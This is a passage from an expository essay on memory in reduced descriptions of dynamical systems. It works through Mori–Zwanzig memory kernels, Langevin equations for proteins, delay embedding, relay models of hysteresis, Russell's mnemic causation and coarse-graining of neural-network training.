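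The equation is exact, but Wang and colleagues point out that it isn't yet a model of the observed variables alone, because the kernel and the noise term still contain the hidden variables' law of motion. The noise term also contains their starting values. In one test, they simulated a chain of five oscillators and hid two of them. The equation reproduced the motion of the other three to within numerical error, but they used their knowledge of the full system to calculate the kernel. Someone with only the observations has to estimate the kernel and find another way to deal with the unknown starting values.

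One way to handle the hidden variables is to average over them. Lapolla and Godec's *Manifestations of Projection-Induced Memory* shows that the resulting probabilities for where the reduced variables go next, given where they started, generally depend on the starting distribution of the full state. The top-to-random card shuffle in the previous section is an example.

### One motion, several kernels

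The kernel depends on the projection as well as on the system. Instead of setting y to zero, P could replace y with a better guess based on x. If x stayed constant, y would settle at x/2, so one natural choice is to replace y with x/2 wherever it occurs. Another is to replace it with 0.618x, since 0.618 is the ratio of y to x that the system approaches in the long run. Repeating the calculation for each guess gives three equations for the same x:

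| Guess for y | Markovian term | Memory kernel | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x | e^(−2s) | e^(−2t) y(0) |
| 0.5x | −0.5x | 0.25 e^(−2.5s) | e^(−2.5t) (y(0) − 0.5x(0)) |
| 0.618x | −0.382x | 0 | e^(−2.618t) (y(0) − 0.618x(0)) |

All three equations are exact and have the same solutions. With the second guess, the total weight on the past falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and with the third there is no memory term. Changing the projection only moves the missing information from one term to another, so for x(0) = 1, each equation still gives a starting slope of −1 when y(0) is 0 and 0 when y(0) is 1.

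So we can't judge from the size of the kernel alone how much an observer gains from remembering x. Even in the third equation, past readings help with prediction, because they reveal how large the noise term is. Conditional mutual information, the measure from the previous section, avoids this problem because it depends on the variables and the starting distribution, but not on a choice of projection.

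Lin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Regression-based projection for learning Mori–Zwanzig operators*, note that there are infinitely many possible projections. One common choice sets the hidden variables to zero. Zwanzig's projection replaces each quantity with its average over all the full states that share the same reduced values. This is the best possible guess, but it is hard to estimate from limited data. Mori's projection uses only the best linear guess, which is much easier to calculate but can leave a large error. Lin and colleagues provide options between these two by showing that any regression method, including a neural network, can serve as the projection.

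*Lecture 11* uses Mori's projection to show that, for a single slow variable near equilibrium, the noise is uncorrelated with the variable's starting value and the memory kernel is proportional to the correlation between the noise at two times. Physicists call this proportionality a fluctuation–dissipation relation. It means that the friction on a particle in a fluid and the random kicks it receives both come from the motion of the surrounding molecules.

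### The dispute over the Langevin equation

In practice, people who study large molecules usually don't derive their equation from a projection. They pick a single variable x, such as the fraction of a protein's contacts that have formed, and fit an equation of the form

m x″ = −W′(x) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) x′(s) ds + f(t).

Here m is an effective mass and x″ is the acceleration. W is the potential of mean force. It is low where x spends most of its time and high where x rarely goes, so its slope pulls x towards its most likely values. The integral is friction that depends on past velocities, and f is a random force linked to the kernel K by a fluctuation–dissipation relation.

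Glatzel and Schilling (2021), in *The Interplay between Memory and Potentials of Mean Force*, argue that this equation is neither exact nor, in general, a controlled approximation. Zwanzig's projection gives the force from W under certain conditions, but the memory term is then generally a nonlinear function of past positions and velocities. Mori's projection gives a linear memory term and the fluctuation–dissipation relation, but then the force is also linear in x, like that of a spring. Glatzel and Schilling knew of only two published derivations of the popular equation, and they contend that both switch projections partway through.

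In their own derivation, they rewrite Zwanzig's projection as Mori's projection onto infinitely many functions of the chosen variables. The memory term becomes an infinite sum, and the popular equation keeps only the first part. The sum isn't an expansion in a small quantity, so nothing guarantees that the rest is small. They conclude that researchers have to test the equation separately for each system.

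In *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force*, Ayaz, Dalton and Netz (2022) ran such a test on a simulated butane molecule in water. Butane has a chain of four carbon atoms, and x was the angle by which the chain twists around its middle bond. The memory term had a nonlinear part, and the random force did not follow the bell curve that modellers usually assume, so the popular equation did not describe the motion correctly even for this small molecule.

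Héry, Tepper and Netz (2026), in *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations*, use one projection for the force and a second for the memory to derive four exact equations. Two of these combine a nonlinear force with friction that is linear in past velocities, although the effective mass depends on x. The usual relation between the kernel and the random force, however, holds only under a restrictive condition. These results support Glatzel and Schilling's conclusion about the popular equation as a whole, but show that most of its form can be exact.

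Whether the differences matter depends on what a researcher wants to predict. From simulations of the small protein villin, Héry and colleagues extracted nearly identical kernels with three versions of the equation. The version with a constant mass reproduced how often x took each value but got the distribution of velocities at a given x wrong. The other two reproduced both accurately.

### When the past can be ignored

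Suppose we replace 2y with 100y in the original example, so that y′ = x − 100y. The equation for x becomes

x′(t) = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−100(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−100t) y(0).

Now the kernel gives significant weight only to the last few hundredths of a time unit, and x hardly changes in that time. We can therefore replace x(s) in the integral with x(t), which leaves x(t) times the area under the kernel, or 1/100. The noise term also disappears almost at once, so

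x′ ≈ −x + 0.01x = −0.99x.

The exact long-run decay rate is 0.9899, so the approximation is very good. In the original example, the same approximation gives x′ ≈ −0.5x, but the exact long-run rate is 0.38. It is less accurate there because x changes by about a sixth in the half time unit the kernel takes to fall to 37% of its starting value.

Memory becomes negligible when the hidden variables adjust much faster than the visible ones change, a condition called time-scale separation. Schilling notes that physicists often use this condition to justify simplified models. The classic case is Brownian motion, the jittering of a small particle suspended in a fluid. The fluid's molecules move so much faster than the particle that Paul Langevin could treat their kicks as having no memory.

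A model without memory doesn't always work for a single water molecule. *Memory and Friction* (Dalton, Klimek and colleagues, 2024) reviews computer simulations in which friction becomes important for a molecule's motion after about 19 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The memory in that friction lasts 1 to 10 picoseconds, or roughly 50 to 500 times as long. At 380 kelvin, a model without memory correctly predicts how far the molecule typically travels in a given time. At 280 kelvin, just above the freezing point of water, it doesn't. The review attributes the difference to interactions between the molecules, such as hydrogen bonds, which matter less at high temperatures.

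In *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction*, Dalton, Ayaz and colleagues (2022) extracted the memory kernels for eight fast-folding proteins from published simulations and found that memory shortened some folding times by as much as a factor of 10. Memory might seem safer to ignore in protein folding, because proteins spend a long time folded or unfolded and rarely cross the energy barrier in between. For example, α₃D, a protein of 73 amino acids, completed 12 folding and unfolding events in 707 microseconds of simulated time.

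To judge whether memory matters here, the 2024 review compares the memory time with the diffusion time rather than the folding time. The diffusion time is how long the variable would take to wander the distance to the top of the barrier if there were no barrier. For the eight proteins, the memory time ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the diffusion time. In a simpler simulation of a particle crossing a barrier, a short memory time sped up the crossings. Once the memory time exceeded about a tenth of the diffusion time, crossings slowed down again, and the crossing time eventually grew with the square of the memory time. In both regimes, the memory time was far shorter than the average wait for a crossing. Showing that hidden variables relax faster than the event of interest therefore doesn't rule out an effect of memory.

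A more direct check is whether a memoryless model gives consistent answers. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) describes how researchers fit such a model to pairs of observations separated by a delay, then refit it with longer delays. If the estimated relaxation times stop changing, the memory has probably faded within the delay. Longer delays leave fewer independent pairs in the same data, so the check can require more data.

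### Adding variables

One way to remove memory is to put variables back into the description. In the original example, we can call the memory integral M(t). Its rate of change is M′ = x − 2M, which has the same form as the equation for y. The equations for x and M therefore contain no integral over the past. If M starts at y(0) instead of zero, it also includes the noise term.

This technique is called Markovian embedding, and it doesn't require knowing what the hidden variables are. A kernel that is a sum of five decaying exponentials, for instance, needs five extra variables. In the version that Dalton and colleagues review in *Memory and Friction*, each extra variable behaves like a small particle attached to x by a spring and dragged through a fluid. Random kicks to these imaginary particles supply the noise. A modified version works for kernels that oscillate as they decay.

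*Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins* (2025) reports that a sum of exponentials works well for these proteins if each memory time is a constant multiple of the one before. A small set of extra variables can then represent the effect of thousands of atoms on the chosen variable. But quite different hidden mechanisms can produce the same kernel, so a good fit doesn't identify the mechanism. Weare and Dinner also caution that no simple form of kernel fits every system.

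### Using delayed copies

The other way to remove memory is to keep some earlier readings of x and treat them as part of the present state, as DQN did with its last four screens. This is called delay embedding. In the original example, if an observer reads x once every time unit, two readings are enough:

x(next) = 0.755 x(now) − 0.050 x(before).

If x falls from 1 to 0.514, its next value is 0.339, and if it falls from 1 to 0.787, its next value is 0.544. The rule is exact apart from rounding and doesn't contain y(0), because the two readings of x determine y.

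Floris Takens proved in 1981 that something similar works for a wide class of nonlinear systems. His theorem assumes that the full state moves deterministically on a smooth, bounded space without edges (a compact manifold), and that the motion is smooth and can be run backwards. If the space has m dimensions and an observer records one smooth function of the state, 2m + 1 readings equally spaced in time generically determine the full state. "Generically" means that an arbitrarily small change to the motion or to the observed function can remove any exception.

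The mass on a spring is an exception when the delay is exactly half a period. The earlier position is then always the negative of the present one, whatever the velocity, so it adds no information. With a delay of a quarter of a period, the earlier position determines the velocity exactly.

The original theorem also assumes that the motion and the measurements contain no randomness. The coin tosses announced one step late violate this assumption because every step adds a new random toss. Even for a deterministic system, 2m + 1 readings can be impractically many if m counts every atom in a protein and its surroundings.

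### Two different uses of the past

Delay embedding and the Mori–Zwanzig equation can give the same past reading different weights. If we set y to zero in the projection, the Mori–Zwanzig equation for readings of x taken once every time unit is

x(next) = 0.514 x(now) + 0.074 x(1 ago) + 0.018 x(2 ago) + … + noise.

The noise term is what remains of y(0). This equation and the two-reading rule make exactly the same predictions for x, but the previous reading has a positive weight in the Mori–Zwanzig equation and a negative weight in the two-reading rule. The weight is positive in the Mori–Zwanzig equation because x raised y, which then raised x. In the two-reading rule, the previous reading is evidence about y. The higher x was before, the faster it must have fallen to reach its present value, and the lower y must be.

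The distinction matters when interpreting the weights of a model trained on past data. Lin and colleagues criticize studies that fit a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, and then describe what it has learned as Mori–Zwanzig memory. A Mori–Zwanzig kernel must satisfy a generalized fluctuation–dissipation relation, which determines each part of the kernel from the noise term one step earlier. A network trained only to predict well may have learned a form of delay embedding instead. Lin and colleagues also cite work arguing that the Mori–Zwanzig memory vanishes with the best possible delay embedding.

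Weare and Dinner explain that delay embedding enlarges the state, so adding ten earlier readings of three variables to the current ones means working with 33 numbers. But it lets researchers use methods designed for Markov processes unchanged, and some have used it to describe the folding of small proteins with only a few physical variables. The Mori–Zwanzig approach instead keeps the original variables and corrects the equation for their motion. In simulations of a nine-unit peptide switching between left-handed and right-handed helices, adding memory terms cut the delay needed for accurate results about tenfold. For a simulated pair of insulin molecules separating, a single memory term was enough, partly because the description already included most of the slow motion.

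## Hysteresis, and whether the past acts only through the present

The memory kernels of liquids and proteins fade with time. Other systems keep the effects of their past until something disturbs them, and the standard example is a magnet.

### Magnets and switches

A current in a coil of wire produces a magnetic field, which magnetizes an iron bar inside the coil. When the current stops, the field disappears but the iron stays partly magnetized, often for years. Removing the magnetization takes a current in the opposite direction. So with no current, the bar can be magnetized in either direction or not at all, depending on which currents ran through the coil earlier.

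The physicist James Alfred Ewing found a related effect in the nineteenth century when he twisted magnetized wires back and forth. His measurements followed one curve as he twisted a wire one way and a different curve as he twisted it back. He named the effect hysteresis, from a Greek verb for coming later or behind. *On the rationale for hysteresis in economic decisions* (Rios, Rachinskii and Cross, 2017) quotes his remark that the curves show "a persistence of previous state". A system has hysteresis when its response to the same input value depends on past inputs.

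In 1935 the physicist Ferenc Preisach modelled a magnet as a large collection of on–off switches, or relays. Each relay has two thresholds, a and b, with a above b. If u is the input (for a magnet, the field), the relay follows three rules:

- it is on if u is at or above a;
- it is off if u is at or below b;
- if u is between b and a, it stays as it was.

Only the third rule involves the past. The model's output is a weighted sum of the relays that are on. The relays stand roughly for small regions of the iron whose magnetization reverses abruptly. Rios and colleagues cite the Barkhausen effect as evidence that the small parts of a magnet respond in jumps. In this effect, a loudspeaker connected to a pickup coil crackles while the field around a piece of iron changes smoothly.

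Relays also describe things other than magnets. Cross (1993), in *On the Foundations of Hysteresis in Economic Systems*, gives the example of foreign firms that entered the American market when the dollar was high. Entering cost them money that they couldn't get back by leaving, so they stayed when the dollar fell. Each firm acts like a relay that switches on at one exchange rate and off at a lower one. Rios and colleagues describe an experiment on perception with the same structure. The experimenters slowly increased the density of dots forming a letter K until people saw it, then slowly reduced the density. People kept seeing the letter at densities at which they hadn't noticed it before.

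### Two relays

A model with two relays is enough to show how different pasts can give the same output. Relay 1 switches on when the input rises to +1 and off when it falls to −1. Relay 2 switches on at +3 and off at −3. Both start off, and the output is the number of relays that are on.

Suppose the input goes from 0 up to 4, down to −2 and back to 0. At 4 both relays are on. On the way down, relay 1 switches off at −1, but relay 2 stays on because the input never reaches −3. When the input returns to 0, relay 2 is still on and relay 1 is still off, so the output is 1.

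Now suppose the input goes from 0 up to 2 and back to 0. Relay 1 switches on at +1 and stays on, while relay 2 never switches on. The output is again 1. The two cases have the same input and the same output, but they respond differently to the next change:

| Input path | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Output at 0 | Output if the input falls to −1.5 | Output if it rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, −2, 0 | off | on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
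| 0, 2, 0 | on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Input and output together are therefore not a closed description, but the input and the settings of the two relays are, because the three rules depend on nothing else. Anyone who knows the relay settings can predict how the output will respond to any future input, and knowing the input's past path would not improve the prediction.

An observer who can't see the relays can work out their settings from the output's current value and its last different value, because relay 1 always switches before relay 2, in both directions. If the output is 1 and was last 0, relay 1 is on and relay 2 is off. If it was last 2, relay 1 has switched off and relay 2 is still on. That last change could have happened long ago, since neither relay switches while the input stays between −1 and +1. So, as with the even process, the observer needs to remember only one bit, but no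 fixed length of record is always enough to recover it.

An observer with no record could find out which relay was on by, for example, lowering the input to −1.5 and watching the output. If it was relay 1, this test also switches it off.

With more relays, more combinations of relay states can give the same output. If there are ten relays, and relay k switches on at +k and off at −k, all 1,024 combinations of on and off are possible when the input is 0. An experimenter can set relay 10 by swinging the input to +10.5 or −10.5, then relay 9 by swinging it to +9.5 or −9.5, and so on down to relay 1. The output has only 11 possible values, and 252 of the combinations give an output of 5.

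### Which parts of the past matter

Most of the input's past usually makes no difference. Suppose the input in the first example had gone 0, 2, −2, 4, −2, 0 instead of 0, 4, −2, 0. The extra swing to 2 and −2 switches relay 1 on and then off, but the rise to 4 switches both relays on either way, so the final settings are the same. Any rise to +3 or above switches both relays on, and any fall to −3 or below switches both off, so nothing before the most recent such rise or fall affects the relays' current settings.

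The same thing happens with any number of relays. Suppose the input rises from a low point m to a peak M, wanders about between m and M, and then comes back to M. Every relay now has the same setting as on the first visit to M:

- Relays with an on-threshold at or below M are on both times, because an input of M switches them on.
- Relays with an on-threshold above M can't switch on during the wandering. Any of them that were already on at m have an off-threshold below m, so they can't switch off either.

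This property is called return-point memory. If the input then rises above M, the old peak and every change in the input since then stop having any effect, which researchers call wiping-out.

Suppose many relays all start off, and the input then turns at 8, −6, 5, −3 and 2, in that order. Each swing is smaller than the one before, so all five turning points can still affect the settings. If the input now rises to 6, it wipes out the turning points at 5, −3 and 2, and only 8 and −6 still matter. If it rises to 9, it wipes out those two as well. Rios and colleagues describe the result as a "selective, erasable memory" of the extremes that no later extreme has overtaken. Even after thousands of small swings, the settings may depend on only three or four of these extremes.

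In a system with fading memory, the influence of a past value depends on its age. With the relays, the input of 4 has the same effect on relay 2 whether it occurred a minute ago or a decade ago. The effect lasts until a large enough swing in the input, which removes it at once. In a real magnet, heat can occasionally flip a region, so the memory does fade, though sometimes extremely slowly. A researcher who keeps only recent data will therefore do well when memory fades quickly but may miss the one old peak that determines how a magnet responds.

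Lasting effects don't have to be selective. A bank balance without interest keeps the effect of every deposit indefinitely, but depositing £100 and then withdrawing it leaves the balance where it started. By contrast, raising the input by 2 and then lowering it by 2 leaves relay 1 on, while a rise and fall of 0.5 changes nothing. Isaac (1992), in *Hysteresis*, explains that economists use the word for both kinds of system. In linear models, lasting effects come from a unit root, meaning that last period's value carries over in full, as a bank balance does. Isaac also complains that some economists use "hysteresis" for any influence of the past on the present, in which case the word means little more than that the system changes over time.

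The mathematician John von Neumann raised the puzzle of how the brain copes with far more input than it can store, which selective memory might help to solve. In Rios and colleagues' version, the brain has 10¹³ connections that each store one bit, but takes in about 2.8 × 10²³ bits over 60 years, so it can store less than one ten-billionth of its input. They speculate that nerve cells may have thresholds like those of relays, so that most inputs leave no lasting mark. The figures are very rough, and an ordinary fading memory would also discard most of the input.

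### Can a past event be a direct cause?

Someone who opens the box can see the relays. If nobody had ever managed to open one, and people knew only that boxes with different pasts respond differently, should they conclude that the past acts directly on the present?

Bertrand Russell considered this possibility for human memory in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). The smell of peat smoke may remind you of an earlier time you smelled it. It won't do the same for someone who has never smelled it before, even if nobody can find the relevant difference between your brains. If the same cause always has the same effect, the smell can't be the whole cause, so Russell proposed to count the earlier occasion as part of it. He called this mnemic causation, meaning that a past event may be part of the proximate cause of a present one, rather than the start of a chain of causes leading to it. He noted similar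 cases in dead matter, such as magnetized steel, which looks just like unmagnetized steel.

The word "mnemic" came from the German biologist Richard Semon. *Richard Semon and Russell's Analysis of Mind* (Pincock, 2006) reports that Russell studied Semon's books in the summer of 1919, after the psychologist Adolf Wohlgemuth recommended them. Semon believed that every experience leaves a physical change in the body, which he called an engram and philosophers usually call a memory trace. Russell thought Semon was probably right, but he wanted to state the known laws of memory without assuming something nobody had observed. He pointed out that brain damage can destroy memories, which shows that a suitable brain is necessary for remembering, but not that the brain's present state is sufficient without the past event. At the end of *The Analysis of Mind*, as Pincock reports, he called it "probable,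 though not certain" that mnemic causation derives from ordinary physical causation in nerves and other tissue.

The most common objection to mnemic causation, stated by C. D. Broad, is that a past experience no longer exists and so can't do anything now. Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, rejects mnemic causation but doesn't think this objection refutes it, for two reasons. First, the objection assumes that a cause has to act. On Russell's view, A causes B when events like A are regularly followed by events like B, and such a regularity can hold across a gap in time. Second, even an ordinary cause comes slightly before its effect, so if a cause had to exist at the moment of its effect, memory traces couldn't cause anything either.

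Someone who can't see inside a sealed box of relays can still correctly predict its output using a law in Russell's style. For example, if the input rose to 4, fell to −2 and returned to 0, then lowering it to −1.5 gives an output of 1. The law would be just as useful if the box contained something other than relays.

Now suppose someone opens the box after the input has returned to 0 and switches relay 2 off by hand. The history of the input hasn't changed, so the law still predicts an output of 1 at −1.5, but the output is 0. In another box, where the input has always been 0, someone switches relay 2 on by hand. Lowering the input to −1.5 now gives an output of 1, although the input has never been near 4. So the relay settings determine the response whether or not the usual past events produced them. The past would act directly only if two boxes with the same relay settings and the same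 current input responded differently because their histories differed.

A defender of Russell could add the tampering to the law, since it is also a past event. But the law would then need a new clause each for a screwdriver, a power cut and a strong magnet, whereas someone who knows the relay settings needs no such clauses. Bernecker grants that mnemic causation is more economical because it does without traces. That advantage disappears once people can reach the traces and change them.

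This test also suggests that to answer Russell's point about brains, one would have to produce the trace without the experience. Bernecker found the evidence inconclusive in 2001. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, for example, had electrically stimulated the temporal lobes of 520 patients, but only 40 of them reported flashbacks. Better evidence came in 2019, when neuroscientists gave mice a liking or a dislike for an odour they had never smelled by stimulating selected nerve cells with light.

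### Bernecker's case for traces

Since the physical evidence didn't settle the matter, Bernecker based his case for traces on what we mean by remembering. One of his arguments concerns storage. Someone who witnessed an accident last year can describe it today, and has had that ability ever since, even while asleep. Bernecker thinks a defender of mnemic causation can't explain what maintains the ability without a trace, which would make memory as mysterious as telepathy.

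But a defender could reply that nothing maintains it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had some sympathy for Russell's idea, asked why a law of nature shouldn't connect the first and last states of a system without covering the states in between. Such a law would be very strange but not contradictory. Still, whenever we have been able to look inside systems like this, as with magnets, we have found something that carries the influence, which is evidence against such a law.

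Bernecker's other argument is that remembering has to meet different standards when a memory forms and when it is recalled. The first standard is that what is stored has to depend on what happened. He illustrates it with a depressed man who later recalls every meeting as unpleasant, whatever it was like. Even when he is right that a meeting was unpleasant, he isn't remembering it, because he would have recalled it that way in any case.

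Recall itself doesn't have to meet this standard. Bernecker imagines a man who has taken a drug that makes him believe any suggestion about his past. If he recalls an event unprompted, he remembers it, even though a suggestion could have led him to describe it without remembering it. Bernecker concludes that memory needs at least two causal links, one from the experience to a trace and another from the trace to the recall. Mnemic causation has only one link, from the experience to the recall, and no single standard fits both cases.

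Bernecker's examples show only that our idea of memory distinguishes storing from retrieving, not that brains contain traces. He treats traces as theoretical constructs, comparable to the equator or a centre of gravity. With the relays, we can see both links separately. The rise to 4 switches relay 2 on, and later lowering the input to −1.5 reveals its setting.

### When history stands in for the present

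In the social sciences, the dispute is usually about explanation rather than memory traces. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed it in an article on hysteresis in 1976. His example, as Isaac recounts it, comes from Marxism, which distinguishes a society's economic basis (how it organizes production) from its superstructure (its laws, politics and ideas). On the standard reading, the current basis b determines the current superstructure s. Elster contrasted this with a version in which the past superstructure matters too:

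sₜ = s₁(bₜ, sₜ₋₁).

He then suggested that the reference to the past might be unnecessary. Perhaps the old superstructure shaped the present culture c, and culture now affects the superstructure. If cₜ = c(sₜ₋₁), we can write

sₜ = s₂(bₜ, cₜ),

which mentions only the present. On this view, the past appears in the explanation because the description of the present is incomplete.

The relays fit this pattern. A rule for predicting the output needs past inputs only if the description leaves out the relay settings. The relays also show that we must be able to measure the replacement variable without knowing its history, as we can with a relay setting. If the only way to find out a society's "culture" is to look up its past superstructure, then c is another name for the past and the second equation explains no more than the first. Isaac similarly says that the algebra alone doesn't remove the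 hysteresis. In his view, a system has hysteresis if an investigator judges that its current state is best understood through its past, and rewriting the equations needn't change that judgement.

Isaac distinguishes two kinds of hysteresis. In ontological hysteresis, the past would act directly on a later time, as in mnemic causation. He rules this out because he thinks that in any causal explanation, an event can affect a later time only by affecting every moment in between. A complete description of the present would then always be enough for prediction. Epistemological hysteresis, a term he takes from Elster, occurs when no workable description of the system can leave out its history. Isaac gives the example of an economist studying wages, who can look up past unemployment rates but can't measure every worker's current skills and expectations.

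Russell would have rejected Isaac's reason for ruling out ontological hysteresis, because he denied that causes have to be connected in this way. For many systems, however, we don't need to settle what "cause" means. The rules for the relays use only the present input and settings, and each step of a neural network's training likewise depends on the past only through the full state.

Epistemological hysteresis depends on what the observer can see, so the same relays may or may not show it. If the box is open, the observer doesn't need the history. If it is sealed and the observer has a log of the inputs from the start, the log is necessary and sufficient for exact predictions. A log that begins only after the input has returned to 0 contains the same input and output in both of the original cases, so it doesn't help until one of the relays switches.

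A system's history can be more convenient to use than its present state, even when both are available. A model magnet with a million relays has a million settings to read. But if the relays all started off and nobody has tampered with them, a handful of turning points in the input is enough to work out every setting. This supports Isaac's view that calling a system hysteretic is partly a judgement about which description is more useful. The turning points still predict the output only because they let us work out the relays' settings. The observer's log of those turning points is also a present trace of the past. If someone loses it, the past events alone don't help anyone predict the output.

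An incomplete description of the present can sometimes replace the history. According to the LessWrong essay *mediators of history*, only a small fraction of the variables in many systems carry the influence of the past over long periods. Time-scale separation, meaning that the others change much faster, lets a researcher leave them out. In a magnet, the direction in which each region is magnetized lasts for years, while the vibrations of the atoms retain no trace of last year's magnetic field. A researcher who wants to avoid using the history could therefore start by looking for the variables that change slowly.

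### Questions the present state can't answer

The relay settings contain everything about the past that affects the future output, but not the whole past. If nobody has opened the box, and relay 2 is on while relay 1 is off, the input must have reached +3 at some point and later fallen to −1 or below without getting as low as −3. The settings don't show when this happened or how many smaller swings there were. Wiping-out destroys that information, so anyone who wants to know how the box reached its present state may need the log.

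Some descriptions of the present also refer to the past by definition. Bernecker discusses the film *Total Recall*, in which a company implants memories of a trip to Mars. Even if the customer had been to Mars, Bernecker argues, the implant wouldn't let him remember it, because his experience there didn't cause the trace. Similarly, a relay switched on by hand affects the output exactly as one switched on by a high input does, but it isn't evidence of a high input. Isaac gives an example from political philosophy. On some theories, whether a distribution of wealth is just depends on whether people acquired their wealth without violating anyone's rights. Two societies could then have the same distribution today and the same prospects, even though only one is just.

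## Network outputs as a reduced description of training

People mostly judge a neural network by its outputs, which makes the outputs a natural reduced description of it. For a fixed list of inputs, let u be the list of the network's outputs. This coarse-graining drops the weights, and a huge number of weight settings give the same u. The loss depends on the weights only through u. If u also determined how training will change u, anyone could forecast a training run from the current outputs, without the weights or earlier checkpoints.

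### The learning operator

To see how the outputs move, it helps to use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Each weight θᵢ then changes at the rate −∂L/∂θᵢ. Since a weight affects the loss only through the outputs, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θᵢ = Σₖ (∂uₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂L/∂uₖ).

The output on example j changes at the rate Σᵢ (∂uⱼ/∂θᵢ) θᵢ′. Substituting the rates of the weights gives

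uⱼ′ = −Σₖ Kⱼₖ ∂L/∂uₖ, where Kⱼₖ = Σᵢ (∂uⱼ/∂θᵢ)(∂uₖ/∂θᵢ).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, call the matrix K the learning operator. Under plain gradient flow, K is the neural tangent kernel. The entry Kⱼₖ measures how strongly an error on example k moves the output on example j, and is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

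Everything on the right-hand side depends on the outputs except K, which depends on the weights. In ordinary linear regression, the outputs are linear functions of the weights, so the derivatives in K are constants and the outputs form a closed description. In a network with more than one layer, weights multiply one another, so the derivatives change as the weights do, and two networks with the same outputs can have different learning operators.

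### A network with two weights

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with about the smallest network that has two layers. It multiplies its input first by w and then by a, with both weights positive. For an input of 1, the output is u = aw. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(u − 2)², so the weights change at the rates a′ = −(u − 2)w and w′ = −(u − 2)a. The output therefore changes at the rate

u′ = a′w + aw′ = −K(u − 2), where K = a² + w².

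A balanced network with weights (1, 1) and an unbalanced one with weights (2, 1/2) both have an output of 1, but K is 2 in the balanced network and 4.25 in the unbalanced one. Both outputs are 1 below the target, so they start to rise at speeds of 2 and 4.25. Someone who knows only that the output is 1 can't tell which speed to expect.

Adding K to the description solves the problem. Its rate of change is

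K′ = 2aa′ + 2ww′ = −4u(u − 2),

which depends only on u. So u and K together are closed. This doesn't make the description any smaller, because two variables have replaced two weights.

The two equations also imply that K² − 4u² never changes. Its rate of change is 2KK′ − 8uu′, and substituting for K′ and u′ gives −8Ku(u − 2) + 8Ku(u − 2) = 0. We can use this to work out K when each network reaches the target:

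| Network | Weights at u = 1 | K at u = 1 | K² − 4u² | K at u = 2 | Weights at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Unbalanced | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 14.06 | 5.48 | (2.15, 0.93) |

Once trained, both networks double any input they receive, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But if the trainer changes the target to 3, the outputs again rise at different initial speeds, 4 for the balanced network and 5.48 for the unbalanced one.

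### What the output's past reveals

An observer who can't see the weights can work out K from the output's recent past, because K = u′/(2 − u). Suppose the observer reads the output twice, 0.01 time units apart. The balanced network's output goes from 1 to 1.020, and the unbalanced network's goes from 1 to 1.042. Dividing the average speed by the average distance from the target gives a K of about 2.0 for the balanced network and 4.3 for the unbalanced one. From then on, the observer can predict the output about as well as someone who measured the weights. As with the ball in flight, a short history can replace one extra variable.

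Recent readings no longer reveal K once training has finished. When both networks' outputs have settled at 2, the latest readings for each are 2, 2, 2, and the formula for K becomes zero divided by zero. The observer then needs readings from before the outputs settled, however long ago that was. Because K² − 4u² is constant, an observer who found that K was 4.25 when u was 1 can calculate that K is now 5.48. An observer without old readings could change the target briefly and watch the response, but this test would alter the network, just as lowering the input to the sealed box of relays alters the box.

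When a network has several outputs, a short stretch of the past reveals less about K. Three outputs have three speeds at any moment, but K has six independent entries. The speeds show how K acts on the current errors, but not how it would act on a different combination of errors. Only the action on the current errors matters for how the outputs are moving now under the current loss. So a brief record of training on one task might predict the next few steps of that task well and still give little idea of how the network would respond to new targets.

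### Wang and colleagues' three theorems

Wang and colleagues prove three theorems about when a summary of a network can replace its weights. In the theorem on "operator descent", the summary is the outputs alone. Under some smoothness conditions, the outputs determine K if and only if any two weight settings with the same outputs also have the same K. This does not hold for the two-weight network, where settings with the same outputs can have different K.

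The exact closure theorem applies to any list of summary variables, such as averages over many weights. The list is closed if and only if all weight settings with the same summary values also give those values the same rates of change. The rates are then functions of the summary variables, which give the summary its law of motion. This closure condition is the counterpart, for continuous training, of the Kemeny–Snell condition for lumpability.

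A closed description may be no smaller than the original, as with u and K. The last theorem therefore deals with size. One of its two parts considers wider and wider networks that all have a summary with the same number of variables. If the laws of motion and the starting values of these summaries approach a limit, the summaries stay close to the limiting solution for any fixed length of training. The error bound grows exponentially with the length of training, so it is of little use for long runs.

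The other part is that a summary needs at least as many variables as there are independent ways for small changes in the weights to alter what the researcher wants to reconstruct from it.

### Fifteen numbers for 720 weights

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on a network with one hidden layer of 240 units. Each unit computes wx + b from the input x, replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by an output weight a. The network's output is the average over all units. Each unit has three weights (w, b and a), so the full state has 720 numbers.

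They trained the network on three inputs, −1, 0 and 1. A unit is "on" for an input if wx + b is positive, and the list of inputs for which it is on is its activation pattern. As long as these patterns don't change, every unit with the same pattern obeys the same equations:

a′ = pw + qb, w′ = pa, b′ = qa.

The numbers p and q are the same for all these units. The number p is minus the sum of the error times the input, taken over the inputs for which the units are on. The number q is minus the sum of the errors on those same inputs.

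The product aw for one unit changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + qwb, which contains only products of pairs of weights. The rate of change of its average over the units with one pattern therefore depends on the averages of a² + w² and wb. Working out the rates for those averages, and for any new ones that appear, adds only ab and a² + b². The averages of aw and ab also determine the outputs, and hence p and q. The five averages for each pattern therefore form a closed set, and since the units in this test had three patterns, 15 numbers were enough.

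Wang and colleagues solved the equations for the 15 averages and, separately, for all 720 weights. The outputs agreed to about one part in 10¹³, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The 15 averages also gave the changing learning operator.

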